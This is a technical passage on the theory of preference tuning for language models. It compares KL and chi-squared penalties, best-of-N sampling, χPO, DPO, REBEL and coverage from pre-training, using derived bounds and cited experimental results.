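| Reference probability | Chi-squared limit | KL limit |
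|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.001 | 0.095 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 0.000001 | 0.043 |

(Names for the two directions of the KL divergence vary. Russo calls $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ the forward divergence, while many papers on RLHF call it the reverse one. The opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$, hardly limits rare answers at all. Moving half the probability to one of them costs at most 0.69 nats, however rare it is, as long as the other answers keep their proportions.)

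### Best-of-N sampling

A simpler way to use a reward model is to draw $N$ answers from the reference model and return the one with the highest predicted reward. This method can return an answer from a set $A$ only if at least one of the $N$ draws falls in $A$, which by the union bound has probability at most $N\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid s)$. The density ratio is therefore at most $N$ for any reward model, and the mean squared error grows by at most a factor of $N$.

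If no two answers have the same score, the exact divergences are easy to find. Let $u$ be an answer's rank among reference answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The highest of $N$ independent draws has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so

$$1+\chi^2=\int_0^1N^2u^{2N-2}\,du=\frac{N^2}{2N-1},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

At $N=1{,}000$, the KL divergence is 5.9 nats, nearly the same as in the example above. But $1+\chi^2$ is only about 500, so with the same reward model the average error is at most 0.022. The actual probability of the rare answers is 0.001, and raising it to 0.5 would take about 693,000 draws per prompt.

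Fine-tuning on answers that pass a filter has a similar property. If a share $q$ of the reference answers to a prompt passes, a policy that imitates those answers perfectly has a density ratio of $1/q$ on them and 0 elsewhere. Russo studies this method, called success conditioning, in general decision processes. The method exactly maximizes the first-order improvement in the success rate subject to a chi-squared constraint, whose size depends on how much the choice of action affects success. The policy therefore changes little when that effect is small. For two equally frequent actions with success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, one round raises the overall rate from 50% to only 50.005%. The guarantee of improvement applies to the success criterion used for filtering, which may be wrong.

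### Small reward error with high regret

In the rare-answer example, the tuned model lost no reward because all true rewards were equal. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives a problem in which the tuned model does lose reward. There is one prompt with four possible answers, and the learner has $n$ comparisons between pairs of answers sampled from the reference model. A common answer has reference probability ½ and reward ½. Two rare answers have reference probability $1/(2n)$ each, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The fourth answer has the remaining probability and reward 0. The learner knows all this except which rare answer has reward 1.

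About 14% of the time, neither rare answer appears in the data, and both possible reward functions fit equally well. If the learner picks the wrong one at $n=10{,}000$, its mean squared error on reference answers is only 0.0001. But with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.05$, the tuned model gives the bad rare answer with probability 0.69. The tuned model's average reward is 0.34 lower than that of always giving the common answer, even though that answer makes up half the reference data. So a very small reward error on the data does not guarantee low regret.

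A stronger penalty helps in this problem, and at $\beta=0.1$ the loss is only 0.011. Huang and colleagues also give a more complicated construction in which no choice of $\beta$ works well.

### Replacing the KL penalty

Now let the penalty be $\beta(1+\chi^2_\pi)$ and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest average predicted reward minus this penalty. For any comparison policy $\pi'$,

$$J(\pi')-J(\hat\pi)\le\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2_{\pi'}}+\beta\big(\chi^2_{\pi'}-\chi^2_{\hat\pi}\big)+\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2_{\hat\pi}}.$$

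The first and last terms are transfer bounds for the two policies, and the middle term uses the fact that $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalized score. The last term might be large, since $\hat\pi$ could be far from the reference model. But $\varepsilon\sqrt z\le\beta z+\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$ for every $z\ge0$, so the penalty on $\hat\pi$ cancels it up to a constant. With $\beta=\varepsilon/\big(2\sqrt{1+\chi^2_{\pi'}}\big)$, the result is

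$$J(\pi')-J(\hat\pi)\le2\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2_{\pi'}}.$$

Only the comparison policy's divergence remains in the bound. This is a form of pessimism that needs no explicit confidence intervals. A developer who doesn't know the right $\beta$ in advance can use $\beta=\varepsilon/2$, but the bound then grows in proportion to $1+\chi^2_{\pi'}$ instead of its square root.

The same argument fails for the KL penalty because $\chi^2_{\hat\pi}$ can be exponentially larger than the KL divergence. If predicted rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the KL penalty has a density ratio $w$ proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, so $w$ can approach $e^{1/\beta}$. Under the chi-squared penalty, $w$ is a linear function of $\hat r$, cut off at zero, and is at most $1+1/(2\beta)$. At $\beta=0.05$ these limits are 485 million and 11. In the problem with four answers, the chi-squared penalty at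 this $\beta$ gives the bad rare answer a probability of 0.00035.

Huang and colleagues build this idea into direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Under a KL penalty, a policy with ratio $w$ is optimal for the reward $\beta\log w$, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO therefore fits the policy to the comparisons as if $\beta\log w$ were the reward model. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), uses $\beta(w+\log w)$ instead, which corresponds to penalizing both the KL and chi-squared divergences. The logarithm keeps every probability positive, which the conversion between policy and reward requires.

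For the best choice of $\beta$, the loss of χPO relative to $\pi'$ is at most of order

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{(1+\chi^2_{\pi'})\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and $V$ bounds the implicit reward differences. The policy class must contain the best policy under the mixed penalty. The exponential factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model. If one answer wins almost every comparison, the data contain little information about how much better it is. Huang and colleagues also prove that no such single-policy guarantee is possible for general preferences, which can be circular.

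They tested both methods by fine-tuning a model with one billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred the tuned model's summary to a baseline.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

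The difference is within the noise at the standard setting (first row). The main advantage of χPO is that it tolerates a weak penalty and long training. This is partly expected, because its total penalty is stronger at equal $\beta$.

### Offline and online preference tuning

Another difference is that DPO evaluates $w$ only on answers in the dataset, while RLHF also samples answers from the current model and applies the KL penalty to them. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that this difference changes the coverage each method needs.

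Suppose there are three answers, and the reference model never gives the third. DPO's implicit reward could be too low by 0.01 on each of the first two. At $\beta=0.05$, this multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.2}$, and the third answer gets the remaining 18%. The learned policy's KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, although the error on the data is tiny. Real language models give every answer some probability, but the problem remains. If the third answer has reference probability one in a million and true reward 0, and the learned policy still gives it about 18%, its implicit reward is about 0.6, which adds less than 0.000001 to the mean squared error.

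For DPO, Song and colleagues prove a guarantee of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{fit}}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{fit}}$ is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the data and $C$ is the largest ratio of any policy to the reference model. This $C$ is at least the number of possible answers, which is about $10^{235}$ for 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. For RLHF with predicted rewards between $-R$ and $R$, the tuned model's KL divergence from the reference model is at most $2R/\beta$, so $C$ can be the largest ratio among policies within that limit. This coefficient is never larger than the one for DPO, but it can still be very large. At $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the limit is 40 nats, while the rare-answer example reached a ratio of 500,000 with a divergence of only 6.2 nats. The theorems distinguish the two methods but don't guarantee good performance for either at realistic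 sizes.

Song and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty to DPO, computed on extra samples from the model, which need no labels. For a summarization model with 2.8 billion parameters, this reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%.

### Regression on relative rewards

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, turn the whole policy update into a regression. In round $t$, the learner draws one answer $a$ from its current policy $\pi_t$ and another answer $b$ from a base distribution $\nu$. It then fits the next policy $\pi$ by minimizing the average of

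$$\Big(\frac1\eta\Big[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_t(a\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi(b\mid s)}{\pi_t(b\mid s)}\Big]-\big[r(s,a)-r(s,b)\big]\Big)^2.$$

A perfect fit gives the exponential update from natural policy gradient, with $\eta r(s,a)$ in the exponent. If the expected squared error is at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{reg}}$ in all $T$ rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi_t)\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{reg}}},\qquad C=\max_{s,a}\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\nu(a\mid s)}.$$

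The answers from $\pi_t$ control the error on the learner's own policy, and those from $\nu$ control the error on the comparison policy. Ignoring constants, the second term is 0.1 when $C=100$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{reg}}=0.0001$.

The reward $r$ in this theorem is the function that the algorithm queries. In the language experiments, this function is a learned reward model, and bounding that model's own error still requires the transfer bound. On the summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, REBEL won 70.2% of comparisons with human-written summaries, against 67.4% for PPO and 53.7% for DPO.

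Gao and colleagues also tried using the best of five samples as the answer from $\nu$ and the worst of five as the answer from $\pi_t$. By the union bound, taking the best of five can reduce $C$ at most fivefold. They note that the worst of five still covers the current policy, but the ratio can be huge. For example, an answer with probability 0.01 and the highest reward is the worst of five only if all five samples are that answer, which has probability $10^{-10}$, so its ratio is $10^8$. One round of this variant nevertheless raised a chat model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 22.9% to 48.3%, compared with 44.9% for DPO on the same data.

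### When the penalized objective is the goal

The case against the KL penalty assumes that the developer cares only about reward. Staying close to the reference model may also be a goal in itself, for example to preserve fluent and varied writing. The KL penalty is then part of the objective, and the loss is quadratic in the reward error, as in the earlier bandit calculation.

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proves that, with sampling in two stages, the number of samples needed to come within $\varepsilon_0$ of the best penalized objective is of order

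$$\max\Big\{\frac{D^2}{\beta^2},\,\frac{1}{\beta\,\varepsilon_0}\Big\}$$

times the logarithm of the size of the reward class, where $D$ measures how well the reference model covers the possible reward errors. For small $\varepsilon_0$, a lower bound matches the second term. Coverage therefore adds a one-time cost and does not multiply the cost of further accuracy. At $D=20$ and $\beta=0.1$, the one-time cost is 40,000 samples before the logarithm, and it dominates until $\varepsilon_0$ falls below 0.00025.

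The one-time sample requirement matters in the rare-answer example. In that example, the reference model maximizes the penalized objective, and the tuned model's objective is $0.072\times6.2\approx0.45$ lower. The fast rate can begin only after the learner has seen enough of the rare answers, which the reference model produces about once in a million samples.

In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) extend the fast rates to online learning with other penalties. An f-divergence is the average of $f(w)$ under the reference model for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, and both KL and chi-squared divergence have this form. Their optimistic algorithm has total regret of order $\log T$ after $T$ rounds, and a second algorithm reaches an objective value within order $1/T$ of the best. The theorems cover KL in both directions and the mixed penalty of χPO. They exclude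 the pure chi-squared divergence and total variation because the proofs require a penalty that keeps all probabilities positive.

The constant in the regret bound depends on the penalty through the largest value of $1/(w f''(w))$ over the policies that are best for some reward in the class. This value is 1 for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and less than 1 for the mixed penalty. For $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$, $1/(w f''(w))$ equals $w$, so the largest density ratio returns as a factor in front of $\log T$. Each result concerns its own penalized objective, so the rates alone don't show which penalty gives the highest true reward.

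### Coverage from pre-training

All the guarantees for a comparison policy require the reference model to give good answers reasonably often. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study how pre-training produces this coverage. They define the coverage profile of a model $\pi$ for a policy $\pi'$ as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi'\|\pi)=\Pr{}_{\pi'}\Big[\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\ge N\Big],$$

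the share of answers from $\pi'$ that are at least $N$ times rarer under the model. With a correct success check, the shortfall of best-of-N sampling from $\pi'$ is of this order in the worst case, if the number of draws is a suitable multiple of $N$.

A small KL divergence implies good coverage, but only weakly. The function $\log w-1+1/w$ is never negative, and its average under $\pi'$ is at most the KL divergence. Wherever $w\ge N$, it is at least $\log N-1$, so

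$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi'\|\pi)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)}{\log N-1}.$$

For a whole answer the divergence adds up over tokens. If it is 20 nats, guaranteeing a coverage profile of 0.1 takes $N\approx10^{87}$.

Pre-training often does much better than this. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ in the training data and never appears among $n$ records. A model that gives it probability zero has an infinite KL divergence, but it fails to cover only a share $p$ of the answers, which is probably no more than a few times $1/n$. More generally, the log-loss bound for behaviour cloning limits the squared Hellinger distance between the data distribution $\pi_D$ and the model $\hat\pi$ with the highest likelihood. Answers with $w\ge N$ contribute at least $(1-1/\sqrt N)^2$ times their probability to that distance, so for a finite class $\Pi$ that contains $\pi_D$,

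$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D\|\hat\pi)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n\,(1-1/\sqrt N)^2}.$$

With a million candidate models, $\delta=0.01$, 1,000 records and $N=100$, this is 4.5%, regardless of answer length. Chen and colleagues prove a sharper bound, part of which also shrinks like $1/\log N$. In their proof, each record that a model fails to cover lowers its log-likelihood by about $\log N$, so a model with many such records can't have the highest likelihood.

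They trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that the final KL divergence grew linearly with sequence length, while coverage did not depend on it. During training, the KL divergence kept falling, but coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage was the better predictor of best-of-$N$ success when $N$ was large. Developers usually can't measure either quantity, because both depend on the unknown probabilities of the data distribution.

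Coverage of complete answers can still worsen exponentially with their length. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a method that scores partial answers and repeatedly copies the promising ones. Its error bound depends on the density ratio for one token at a time. If that ratio is at most 2 and the scores are perfect, the bound guarantees a total variation error of at most 0.1 on 100-token answers with about two million parallel copies, even though the ratio for complete answers could be as large as $2^{100}$. With imperfect scores, the bound also depends on the chi-squared divergence between the ideal and estimated distributions of partial answers. On the Math500 benchmark, the method with 32 copies beat best-of-32 on most problems. But a smaller estimated chi-squared divergence was not associated with higher accuracy, and problems with a larger divergence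 often had better results.
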